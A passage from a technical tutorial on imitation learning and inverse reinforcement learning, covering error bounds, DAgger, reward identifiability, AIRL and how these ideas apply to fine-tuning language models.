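The learner doesn't know the reward or the action values, so the critic picks the worst test function f from a class that contains the true one. This turns each form of the gap into a payoff that the critic maximises and the learner minimises. With f(s, π) for the average of f(s, a) over a policy's actions, the payoffs are:

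- for rewards, U₁ = (1/T) ( E_expert[Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_learner[Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ)] );
- for action values on the expert's states, U₂ = (1/T) E_expert[ Σₜ (f(sₜ, aₜ) − f(sₜ, π)) ];
- for action values on the learner's states, U₃ = (1/T) E_learner[ Σₜ (f(sₜ, π_E) − f(sₜ, aₜ)) ].

Swamy and colleagues use the opposite sign, which makes no difference because they also allow the negative of every test function.

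The size of the test functions determines how errors grow. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so action values lie between −T and T. To put the games on a common scale, Swamy and colleagues divide rewards by 2 and action values by 2T. Suppose the learner plays well enough to hold the critic's payoff to a share ε of its maximum. Undoing the division and multiplying by the T steps gives the first two bounds:

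rewards: gap ≤ T × 2 × ε = 2εT

action values on the expert's states: gap ≤ T × 2T × ε = 2εT².

On the learner's states, the test functions are the expert's own action values. One wrong action changes these by at most H, the recoverability (Ross and colleagues' u), so the critic's payoff is at most H/(2T). The bound becomes

action values on the learner's states: gap ≤ T × 2T × εH/(2T) = εHT.

With 100 steps and ε at 0.1%, the first two bounds are 0.2 and 20. The last bound is 0.1 if the expert can recover at once (H = 1) and 10 if it can never recover (H = 100).

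### Falling off a cliff

Swamy and colleagues use an example called CLIFF to show that the first two bounds can't be improved by more than a constant factor. The expert walks along a cliff edge and never steps off. Anyone who steps off stays at the bottom for the rest of the episode and loses 1 per timestep.

Suppose the learner steps off at the start with probability p and otherwise copies the expert. A critic that picks rewards can penalise every step at the bottom, so its average payoff is about p. If that payoff must stay below ε, p can be at most about ε, so the learner loses at most about εT.

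When a critic compares actions on the expert's states, the learner and expert disagree at only one of the T steps. The critic's average payoff is therefore p/T, where p is the probability that the learner falls. If that payoff is limited to ε, p can be as high as εT, and the learner then loses εT² on average. With 100 steps and ε at 0.1%, the learner that matches rewards falls in 0.1% of episodes and loses 0.1 on average, while the one that matches action values falls in 10% and loses 10.

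Querying the expert doesn't help here because the expert would also be stuck at the bottom of the cliff, so the learner can't learn anything from its answers. The critic again detects a disagreement at only one step, and p can again be εT. Since H is about T on the cliff, the loss reaches the εHT bound. Swamy and colleagues prove only a weaker result, that the loss in this game can be of order εT.

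The three bounds also don't show how rare mistakes must be to achieve a given ε. Suppose the learner could fall at any step and has an error rate of 1%. Over 100 steps it loses 36.6 on average, however it was trained. To lose less than 1, it needs an error rate of about 1 in 5,000. Reward matching has a linear bound because a small ε already implies that such mistakes are very rare, which may be difficult to achieve.

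H is a worst case over the permitted rewards, so permitting one more reward can raise it. If a swerve scratches the car's paint but the expert returns to the Road at once, H is small unless a permitted reward depends on the paint. The scratch would lower such a reward at every remaining step, so H would grow with T.

### Where the known methods belong

| What the learner matches | What it needs | Order of the bound | Methods |
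|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The environment | εT | Maximum entropy, margin planning, GAIL |
| Action values on the expert's states | Recordings only | εT² | Behavioural cloning, ValueDICE |
| Action values on the learner's states | The environment, and an expert who answers queries | εHT | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

Behavioural cloning belongs in the second row even though it doesn't use action values explicitly, because a learner that takes the expert's actions in the expert's states matches every function of those actions, including any action value. The bound is a worst case for a fixed ε, and with the logarithmic loss ε can shrink as episodes get longer.

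ValueDICE, a 2019 method by Kostrikov and colleagues, starts from a comparison of occupancy measures, which would normally require running the policy. It avoids this by writing the test function as

f(s, a) = v(s, a) − E[v(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the learner would take there. Along the learner's own trajectories the terms cancel, as they do in potential shaping, leaving only the value of v at the start. The recordings already contain starting states, so they are all the method needs. But v is now a sum over many steps, like an action value, and its size can grow with T.

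In 2021, Swamy and colleagues tested new methods of each type on simulated control tasks. Their reward-matching method did better than GAIL on every task, and on one it needed far less data than cloning. Their method for recorded data did about as well as cloning and ValueDICE on most tasks. With enough data, cloning also matched the expert, so these tasks couldn't show the quadratic growth that separates the bounds.

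### Asking the expert

In DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", Ross and colleagues query the expert in the following loop:

1. Record the expert, and train a policy on the recordings by supervised learning.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
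5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, then return the policy that does best on validation data.

In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, because a poor policy may visit many states that later policies never reach.

Each round is a new supervised learning problem, and its states depend on the policy from the round before. By training on all the data so far, DAgger follows a strategy from online learning known as "follow the leader". Under suitable conditions on the loss, the policies' average error on their own states approaches the error ε_N of the best single policy on all the collected states. At least one policy must do as well as the average. After a number of rounds of order uT, ignoring logarithms, that policy satisfies

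gap ≤ uTε_N + a constant.

With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and u equal to 1, the main term of DAgger's bound is 1, whereas the T²ε bound for cloning allows a loss of 100. The error rates aren't directly comparable, though, because DAgger's policy has to learn the right action in more varied states, so ε_N may be larger than a clone's error rate on the expert's states.

Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. A planner makes the method much more practical because it can label any number of states without tiring a human expert.

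More queries to the expert don't help if the loss function is wrong. In a drone simulation by Swamy and colleagues, the expert flew around trees on either side. DAgger learned the average of the expert's actions and crashed into the first tree. Their variant, DAeQuIL, replaces the fixed loss with a critic. With test functions that reward swerving away from a tree in either direction, it got through the forest. AggreVaTe, an earlier alternative, uses the expert's action values instead of its actions, so it can distinguish serious mistakes from harmless ones.

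### What reward matching costs

Reward matching has a linear bound even when mistakes are irreversible, and it doesn't require querying the expert, but finding a policy that matches the rewards is difficult.

In an example called TREE, each action leads to a new branch, and the expert always takes the rightmost one. To match rewards, the learner has to choose all T actions together, because the early ones determine which states it can reach later. With |A| actions at each step, there are |A|^T possible trajectories. Action-value matching places the learner at one node per level, where it chooses a branch, so there are only about |A| × T options. With 3 actions and 20 steps, that is 60 options instead of about 3.5 billion trajectories.

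In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that standard reward-matching methods can need on the order of |A|^T interactions to find a policy whose value is within half the best possible value of the expert's. This can happen in TREE even though a single recording of the expert shows the right path. These methods use the recordings only to choose the reward, so the reinforcement learning step searches for a good policy without using them.

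### Starting from the expert's states

Their remedy is to start the learner's practice runs in states that the expert visited. One version works backwards from the last step to the first. At each step, it places the learner in the states the expert visited at that step and trains a policy for that step, while the policies for later steps stay fixed. The learner chooses only one action at each stage, so it never has to search through whole trajectories.

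Another version trains a single policy for all steps. It picks a random time, places the learner in a state the expert visited at that time, lets it take a random action, and then follows the current policy to the end. The total reward that follows estimates the action's value. In both versions, the number of interactions per round is of order T³|A|²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, instead of growing exponentially with T.

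But the εT² bound returns, because the learner trains in the expert's states and may not reach them when it acts from the start. It still has an advantage over cloning because it learns from the consequences of its actions. Suppose the learner moves along a grid with three rows, and only the bottom row is bad. The expert stays in the middle. The learner's policy for the second step has a flaw that moves it down one row in 10% of episodes, and its policies for later steps go straight. If the learner clones the expert's first action, it stays in the middle at first and ends up in the bottom row in 10% of episodes. If it tries out different first actions and follows each with its own policies for the remaining steps, it learns that moving up is safer, because the flaw then takes it only to the middle row.

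Swamy and colleagues also propose FILTER, which mixes restarts from the expert's states with restarts from the usual starting states. Its loss is at most the smaller of two bounds, the εT² bound for expert restarts and the linear bound for ordinary reward matching, each of which depends on its own error. They couldn't prove that training on the mixture makes both errors small.

In the 2023 experiments, every method had 25 demonstrations. The researchers sometimes replaced the policy's action with a random one to make the walking tasks hard enough for cloning to fail. FILTER learned much faster than ordinary reward matching on four of five tasks. Restarting from expert states every time worked best in mazes, where exploration is difficult, but restarting from them half the time worked better for walking. FILTER requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state, which is rarely possible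 with a physical robot.

### One function for both policy and reward

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the alternation between choosing a reward and searching for a policy. They use the soft equations from maximum causal entropy, in which an action-value function Q determines both the soft value V of each state and the policy. The same function also determines a reward, because Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

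r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

In Ho and Ermon's game, the critic chooses a reward and the learner responds with the best policy for it. If the critic chooses Q instead, the response is already known. Its expected total of reward and causal entropy is V at the starting state s₀. The game therefore reduces to a single maximisation over Q:

E_expert[ φ(r(s, a)) ] − (1−γ) E[V(s₀)].

The first expectation uses the expert's occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1. The concave function φ determines the measure of distance between the expert and the learner, as the penalty ψ does in Ho and Ermon's derivation. The whole expression is concave in Q, so any local maximum is global when Q is a table, but this may not hold when Q is a neural network. IQ-Learn therefore solves a reward-matching game by learning action values.

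If the learned action values in the two-state world are those in the table below, the policy swerves 5% of the time on the Road and stays 5% of the time in the Ditch.

| Action | Action value | Reward it implies | Reward if both Ditch values are 2 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Swerve | 7.06 | −1.09 | 0.71 |
| Climb | 9.00 | −0.05 | −2.05 |
| Stay | 6.06 | −2.09 | −2.29 |

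Lowering both action values in the Ditch by the same amount is potential shaping again, and it changes three of the rewards but not the policy. An action-value function determines one reward and one policy, but different action-value functions can give the same policy.

Recordings of a steady driver constrain the learner even less. The objective contains the value of a state only if the expert starts there or a recorded action leads there. Neither is true of the Ditch, so its value doesn't appear in the objective, and the learner's choice there between climbing and staying is as arbitrary as a clone's. Garg and colleagues also have an online version for learners that can interact with the environment.

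Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn outperformed earlier methods by a factor of 3 to 7 on Atari games while using a third of the interactions, and that its rewards correlated strongly with the true rewards on standard benchmarks. Swamy and colleagues object that an action value includes the effects of the environment, so the learner must learn these effects and subtract them to obtain a reward. They also doubt that the method would find a consistent reward in demonstrations from environments with different dynamics.

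### Learners that cannot represent the expert

Most of these guarantees assume that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine what happens when it doesn't.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* shows that the demonstrations contain enough information to find a policy almost as close to the expert as the class allows, with a loss that grows only linearly with the horizon. But the method compares every pair of policies and needs to know the transitions. No practical method exists in general, because in some problems with a class of C policies, getting close to the best value takes on the order of C expert queries or simulated steps, and C can be as large as 2^T. This holds even if the expert answers with exact action values. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise finds that querying an expert outside the class doesn't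 improve the statistical guarantees, whereas a few queries are enough if the expert is inside it.

Further assumptions can make the problem manageable. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* uses ε_Π to measure how much value the learner loses in the expert's states because its policy class excludes the best action. If ε_Π stays small for every policy and reward in their classes, restarting from expert states gives a gap of about Tε_Π, plus errors that more training can reduce. But ε_Π can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

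The paper also argues that the expert's states may not be the right ones to practise from. A humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not reach that point, which makes practising the second half useless. It is better to restart from states that the best available policy would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but imperfect recordings from a similar robot may cover many of its states. In the paper's experiments, adding such data worked better than using the expert's states alone.

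In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) assume that the learner has a class of functions containing the expert's action-value function, instead of assuming that it can represent the expert's policy. This class can be much simpler than one that contains the policy. Suppose a driver passes trees on the left or right depending on the song on the radio, and both sides are equally good. A learner that can't hear the radio can't reproduce the choice, but it can represent the value of each side, because the song doesn't affect those values.

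The OVI algorithm trains a policy for the action-value game on the learner's states, one time step at a time. It runs the policies it has already trained to reach step t, asks the expert for actions in the states it reaches, and trains the policy for step t against a critic that picks action values. The earlier policies stay fixed, so the distribution of states at step t doesn't change while the learner improves its policy for that step.

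The number of expert queries depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate action-value functions, not on the complexity of the expert's policy. With 10 steps, a total reward of at most 1, two actions, 1,000 candidates and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is still about 7 billion queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Viano and colleagues prove that without queries to the expert, the learner needs more data as the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class grows, unless it can make stronger assumptions. A learner that matches only the expert's value may pass the tree on the opposite side from the expert and reach states that the recordings don't cover. An expert who answers queries can tell it what to do in those states.

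In experiments with ten rounds of queries instead of billions, OVI did better than cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that used only recordings. Its advantage was largest when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the expert's. These results don't extend to every kind of limited learner. If a driver brakes for a siren that the learner can't hear, the value of braking also depends on the siren, so the learner can't represent the expert's action values any better than the expert's policy.

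## When is the reward itself worth recovering?

A recovered reward can carry over to a changed environment, show people what the expert cares about, and help a learner outperform an expert that makes mistakes.

Economists have long wanted to recover rewards so that they can predict behaviour when conditions change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recall Lucas's 1976 critique that people change their decision rules when the government changes its policy, so a model that contains only the old rules can't predict the effect of a new policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the example of an analyst who wants to use records of past purchases to predict how customers will respond to a new offer.

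A reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still be useless for this purpose.

### Moving a reward to a new environment

In the Road and Ditch example, potential shaping turned the true reward into 1 for steady driving, 5.5 for swerving, −5 for climbing and −0.5 for staying. Suppose a learner has stored these four numbers. Somebody then reshapes the ditch so that a car that stays put rolls back onto the Road. Under the stored reward, steady driving still scores 10, but alternating between swerving and staying now scores

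(5.5 − 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.81) = 26.6.

The learner therefore drives into the Ditch at every opportunity. The true value of this plan is 5.3.

In the original ditch, the driver always lost the bonus it had gained by swerving. Now the car loses only 0.5 before it leaves, and it can then collect the bonus again. A smaller change would also cause the problem, because swerving earns more than steady driving under the stored reward whenever choosing to stay in the ditch returns the car to the Road more than two times in nine.

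Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain the failure in general terms in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The shaping term depends on where an action leads, so if the learner stores the term's value for each state and action, that value becomes wrong when the action leads somewhere else. A learner that had stored the potentials separately could recalculate the reward for staying as −5, and the alternating plan would score only 5.3.

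### What a maximum-entropy expert reveals

For an expert that follows the maximum-entropy model, rearranging the soft equations gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

With enough data, the learner can estimate the policy and the dynamics, but it doesn't observe the soft value V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function ν of the state can take its place:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)].

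Each ν gives exactly one reward, and only these rewards produce the same policy, so the reward is known up to potential shaping.

In the two-state world, the true reward of 1 on the Road and 0 in the Ditch leads such an expert to head for the Road 71% of the time from either state. These are three of the rewards that explain its behaviour, with the two values of ν for the Road and the Ditch in brackets:

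| Action | Expert's probability | ν = (0, 0) | ν = (13.41, 12.41) | ν = (13.41, 7.41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 71% | −0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| Swerve | 29% | −1.24 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Climb | 71% | −0.34 | 0 | −5 |
| Stay | 29% | −1.24 | 0 | −0.5 |

The middle reward is the true one, and the last is the shaped one that failed above. Cao and colleagues explain the remaining freedom by counting. Here the reward has four entries, but the policy gives only two independent probabilities, one for each state, so two numbers are left undetermined.

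A perfect driver reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes errs. Raising the reward for swerving from 1 to 1.8 didn't change the perfect driver's behaviour, but it would make the imperfect driver swerve more often. How often the driver takes an inferior action shows how inferior it is, provided that the driver's errors follow the assumed model.

### When any compatible reward will do

The reward with ν = 0 is the logarithm of the expert's policy, so a learner can obtain it by behavioural cloning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward is enough to compare policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Under this reward, steady driving scores −3.41 and swerving and staying scores −12.41, a difference of 9, which is the same as under the true reward.

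A learner can even outperform the expert by using log π as its reward. The expert's value is 7.40, because it keeps making mistakes. The plan that maximizes log π is to drive steadily, which has a value of 10. Improving on a maximum-entropy expert in its own environment therefore doesn't require the true reward.

The true reward is worth recovering when the learner has to act in a new environment. Suppose a mechanic swaps the controls on the Road, so that "steady" puts the car in the Ditch and "swerve" keeps it on the Road. A learner with the reward log π still chooses "steady", climbs out and repeats, for a true value of 5.3. With the true reward, it would choose "swerve" and get a value of 10. The reward log π is also not enough for learning the expert's preferences, because it gives steady driving and climbing the same reward and so doesn't show that the driver would rather be on the Road.

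### Watching the expert under two conditions

One way to find the true reward is to observe a second expert with the same goals but a different discount factor. If the second driver discounts by 0.5 per step, it would head for the Road 62% of the time under the true reward but only 18% under the shaped reward. The two rewards give the same prediction at a discount factor of 0.9, but a modest number of observations at 0.5 would distinguish them.

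Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments or discount factors determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains what "sufficiently different" means. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong reward, the observations can't rule that reward out. In the two-state world, any two different discount factors are enough, and so is watching the expert before and after the ditch changes. Starting the expert in a new position adds nothing, because its actions still lead to the same places.

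Small differences help in theory but not much in practice. At a discount factor of 0.89, the true reward predicts 70.9% and the shaped one 69.8%, so sampling error could easily hide the difference. More generally, Cao and colleagues note that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies don't cause large errors in the reward.

The theorem also requires both experts to act on the same reward, an assumption that *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shares. It would be hard to confirm that two drivers differ only in patience.

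### Rewards that depend only on the state

A learner with only one environment can restrict the form of the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, shaping must add the same amount to steady driving and to swerving:

ν(Road) − 0.9ν(Road) = ν(Road) − 0.9ν(Ditch).

This holds only if ν is the same in both states, so only a constant remains undetermined. The argument works because the Road leads directly to both states.

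Suppose a van always alternates between depots and customers, with a discount factor of 0.9 per stop. Adding 9 to the reward at every depot and subtracting 10 at every customer doesn't change the van's choices, since each round trip from a depot adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. A learner therefore can't tell the original reward from the altered one by watching the van. If a new road later connected two depots, a learner with the altered reward might drive between them forever and never make a delivery.

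Fu and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition they call decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of these links must connect all states. Cao and colleagues point out that this isn't always enough. In a world with only one action, random outcomes could link every state, but the expert would have no choices that could reveal its reward. They prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient when outcomes are certain, or when each state offers enough actions with sufficiently varied outcomes.

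Fu and colleagues built the restriction into AIRL, their variant of GAIL. Its discriminator estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where π is the learner's current policy. The networks g and h are meant to learn the reward and the shaping respectively. When the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2, as in GAIL. But here that means f equals log π, so the discriminator still contains the expert's action probabilities. With a state-only reward, certain outcomes and linked states, the only way to split f into its two parts is to make g the true reward and h the soft value V, each up to a constant.

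"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (AIRL) tested whether learned rewards still work when the environment changes after training. In a small maze, the wall was moved so that the path to the goal ran around the other side. Only AIRL with a reward that depended on the state alone reached the goal consistently, while the other methods tried to follow the blocked path. In a second test, a simulated four-legged "ant" was trained to run, and then its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to turn around and crawl with the hind legs. It scored 130, compared with −59 for the policy copied by GAIL, but this was less than half the 316 scored by a policy trained on the true reward.

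The restriction also lowers performance when the environment doesn't change. On the simulated Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions and 892 when it couldn't. GAIL scored 1,643.

Kang argues that AIRL's guarantee holds only if all of its assumptions do, including that the learner matches the expert perfectly. Random outcomes are a particular problem. Suppose half of swerves fail and leave the car on the Road. Steady driving and a failed swerve then produce the same transition, from Road to Road, so f is the same for both. But the expert chooses the two actions with different probabilities, so f can't equal log π for both. Replacing h(s′) with its average over outcomes fixes this, but the learner then needs a further condition on the dynamics to identify the reward.

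### Knowing the reward of one action

Econometricians usually estimate "dynamic discrete choice" models instead, in which people choose the option with the highest value after a random shock is added to each. Kang shows that, with a standard shock distribution, these models predict exactly the same behaviour as maximum causal entropy. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that the whole reward can be recovered if the reward of one action in each state is known. In Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine, which has a known cost.

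Suppose we know that steady driving is worth 1 on the Road and climbing is worth 0 in the Ditch. The formula for r then gives

V(Road) = 1 + 0.34 + 0.9V(Road), so V(Road) = 13.41

V(Ditch) = 0 + 0.34 + 0.9 × 13.41 = 12.41.

Putting these values back into the formula gives 1 for swerving and 0 for staying, as it should. The learner didn't have to assume that the reward depends only on the state.

Kang calls this assumption a normalisation, because every pattern of choices is compatible with some reward that satisfies it. That is enough if we only want to describe the choices, but if we want to use the reward in a changed environment, the assumed numbers have to be correct. If we had set both known rewards to zero for convenience, we would have obtained −0.9 for both swerving and staying. After the mechanic swaps the controls, a learner with this reward drives into the Ditch and climbs out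 again forever, as it did with log π.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the method. Instead of the reward of one action, its GenPQR algorithm needs a known average g(s) of the rewards in each state, under some chosen set of action probabilities μ:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's actions, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
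2. Treat log π(a|s) − g(s) as a reward, and use regression to estimate the action values Q of the policy μ under it.
3. Return Q(s, a), minus its average over μ in that state, plus g(s).

Standard software can do each step, and the method doesn't need a simulator or an alternating game. The average can come from separate records. In medicine, for example, data on past patients' outcomes could supply the average reward of standard care. In the paper's experiments, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier neural-network method that relies on a single action, and was more stable when that action was rare or there were many actions.

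### How much data a reward takes

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study how quickly the reward weights become accurate when the reward is linear in a set of features. They measure an error in the weights by how much it changes the learner's behaviour. With n demonstrations, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Earlier bounds for IRL shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them took four times as much data instead of twice as much.

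When outcomes are certain and the class of rewards contains one that explains the expert, the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's is about d/(2n), where d is the number of features and n is a large number of demonstrations. With 10 features and 1,000 demonstrations, that is 0.005 for a whole trajectory. The researchers also prove that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate in this setting, but they leave open whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible rate when outcomes are random.

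Behavioural cloning achieves the same d/n rate when a policy with d parameters can represent the expert. Which method needs less data therefore depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. A commuter who weighs minutes against tolls has a reward with two weights, but a policy that differs at every junction. A driver who follows a simple habit may be easy to clone, even if no reward in the learner's class explains it.

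These rates measure how quickly the learner finds the best-fitting reward. That reward may still misrepresent what the expert wants if the expert doesn't follow the maximum-entropy model.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

Suppose a driver can take a main road, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or a muddy track, which gives 3 at once and then leaves the car stuck with a reward of 0. The driver has a discount factor of 0.5, so the main road is worth 2 and the driver takes the track. A learner knows the rewards of 1 and 3 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the main road worth 10. To explain the driver's choice, it has to infer that being stuck gives a reward of at least 0.78 per step. If it later had to choose for this driver between being stuck and a slow street with a reward of 0.5 per step, it would choose being stuck.

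Skalse and Abate found in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that none of the standard models of the expert, including optimality and maximum causal entropy, is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about the dynamics. Even a small mistake about either can produce a reward with different optimal policies from the true one.

A good fit doesn't show that the expert was following the maximum-entropy model. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes, for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, there is a reward that explains it under that model.

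Extra assumptions make the model easier to test. With a state-only reward, a maximum-entropy driver in the two-state world must head for the Road with the same probability from both states. If the expert drives steadily 95% of the time on the Road but climbs out of the Ditch only half the time, at least one assumption is wrong. A second environment provides another test, since there may be no single reward that explains the expert's behaviour in both.

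Some wrong models pass every such test. A driver with the opposite reward, who prefers plans that score badly on it as strongly as the real driver prefers good ones, would behave the same way in every environment. Kim and colleagues limit how much value an imperfect demonstrator can lose, but this rules out such a driver only if the limit is tight.

### Copying or optimising

A learner that optimises a wrong reward may do things the expert never did. In the reshaped ditch, a clone of the steady driver keeps driving steadily and collects 10, while the learner with the stored shaped reward swerves at every opportunity. The problem gets worse as the learner gets better at planning, because its search for the highest score is more likely to find plans whose reward is too high by mistake. A weaker planner might not have found the plan worth 26.6.

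The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that even with complete knowledge of how a person behaves, a learner can't do better than that person without a model of the person's mistakes, and that nobody has a good one. His argument supports staying close to the demonstrated behaviour.

But in *Against mimicry* (2015), Christiano also objected to copying because a machine's abilities differ from a person's. For example, an expert in a fast car may overtake safely, but a learner in a slower car that copies the decision to pull out may not get back into its lane in time.

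Matching the expert's results avoids some of these failures without a reward. A learner that aims for the expert's collision rate would wait behind the slower traffic. After the mechanic swaps the controls, a learner that matches the steady driver's feature expectations finds that "swerve" now gives the same 10 visits to the Road. It can relearn the task because the expert's results are still achievable.

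If the Road closes, staying in the Ditch and waiting in the Lay-by are equally far from the expert's feature expectations, so matching those expectations gives no reason to prefer either. A reward could decide between them, but not one inferred only from the steady driver's demonstrations.

One precaution before acting in a new environment is to plan with several rewards that fit the demonstrations. In the reshaped ditch, planning with log π or the true reward leads to steady driving, while planning with the shaped reward leads to alternating. Because these plans differ, the demonstrations can't justify alternating, however high its score, whereas the expert did at least demonstrate steady driving.

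## How does the choice appear in training language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a Markov decision process without a reward. The prompt is the starting state, the text so far is the current state, and the next token is the action. The model's next-token probabilities are its policy. Each action only adds a token to the end of the text, so the dynamics are deterministic and the learner knows them in advance.

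A language model can therefore practise without the simulator a robot would need. It can continue any passage in the demonstrations, which takes only computing time. Models that use tools or talk to people are an exception, because part of their next state comes from the tool's output or the person's reply.

However, practice may also help language models less. A car can return to the road, but a language model can't return to an earlier state, because the text so far contains every earlier token. It can write a correction, but how much that helps depends on the reward. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) illustrated this with a simulated agent whose moves went wrong 10% of the time. Practising raised the agent's success rate by more than 11% compared with learning from flawless recordings alone when it could undo a wrong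 move, but the difference was within the margin of error when it couldn't.

### Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning

After training a model on a large body of general text, developers usually fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) maximises the sum of log π(aₜ|sₜ) over the tokens of those answers, which is the same objective as behavioural cloning. Because the model never trains on text that contains its own mistakes, it is subject to covariate shift, which language researchers call "exposure bias". The earlier bounds for cloning also apply here.

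### Adding a reward to the cloning loss

Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQ-Learn, which learns a single action-value function that determines both a policy and a reward. A language model calculates a number called a logit for each possible next token, and exponentiates and normalises these numbers to get probabilities. The soft equations turn action values into probabilities in the same way, so the logits can serve as action values and also determine the soft value V. Training then minimises

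E_expert[ −log π(a|s) + λ ( log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′) )² ].

The first term is the cloning loss. The second term penalises large rewards on the demonstrated tokens, because the expression inside the square is, up to scale, the reward that explains a maximum-entropy expert's behaviour. When λ = 0, only the cloning loss remains.

Suppose the demonstrations answer a prompt with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and the text ends after the answer. Cloning learns to say "yes" 90% of the time. With the best choice of V, the new objective gives 86.6% at λ = 0.1 and 72.5% at λ = 1, because more equal probabilities require smaller differences in reward. The model's answers become more varied but match the demonstrations less closely.

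If every prompt has only one demonstration and V can take any value in each state, some V makes the penalty zero for any policy. Any benefit must then come from a neural network sharing parameters between states.

The experiments, from 2024, used models that are small by today's standards, including T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. On English-to-German translation, with λ chosen on validation data, a PaLM 2 model's test score rose from 32.3 to 34.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. In the T5 tests, accuracy improved slightly and variety improved more. Each update took 4% longer than cloning on the smallest T5 model and 31% longer on the largest. Adding the model's own text to the training data increased variety further but hardly changed accuracy, and generating that text took longer than the update.

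GAIL was much harder to train. A language model can end its text at any point, so it can avoid negative rewards from the critic by stopping immediately, or collect more positive ones by writing up to the length limit. Wulfmeier and colleagues had to start GAIL from a cloned model and often kept the cloning loss as well.

### Playing against last round's model

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, turned imitation into a game between a model and its earlier self. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model that has already had SFT and repeats the following round:

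1. The current model pₜ answers the prompts in the SFT data.
2. A critic f learns to score the demonstrated answers higher than the model's answers.
3. The learner looks for a policy p that earns a high score from f, minus a penalty of λ KL(p‖pₜ) for moving away from pₜ.

The best policy in step 3 is proportional to pₜ(y|x) exp(f(x, y)/λ), where x is the prompt and y the answer. Rearranging gives f = λ log(p/pₜ), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when f compares two answers. The new model can therefore serve as both critic and learner, and the round reduces to minimising a single loss,

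E[ log(1 + e^(−d)) ], with d = λ log( p(y|x)/pₜ(y|x) ) − λ log( p(y′|x)/pₜ(y′|x) ),

where y is the demonstrated answer and y′ is the model's own.

If each round reaches the minimum, the new model is proportional to pₜ × (p_data/pₜ)^(1/λ), where pₜ is the current model's distribution and p_data is the demonstrator's. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 90% for the demonstrator and 50% for the model. At λ = 1, the model reaches 90% in one round. At λ = 2, it reaches 75% after one round and 84% after two. At λ = 0.5, it overshoots to 98.8% and then falls back to 50%, so a weak penalty can stop the model from settling. If the process does settle, the model matches the demonstrator, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how good it can become.

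In their 2024 tests, four rounds with 50,000 prompts raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the later ones less. More passes of SFT over the full data added less than 1 point. The paper describes the demonstrations as human data, but an OpenAI model wrote them.

Swamy and colleagues prove that one version of this game is just SFT. In their version, the loss is −d, and the answers y′ come from the model as it is being trained instead of from last round's model. Learning from y′ then has no effect on average, because

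E[ ∇ log p(y′) ] = Σ p(y′) × ∇p(y′)/p(y′) = ∇ Σ p(y′) = ∇1 = 0.

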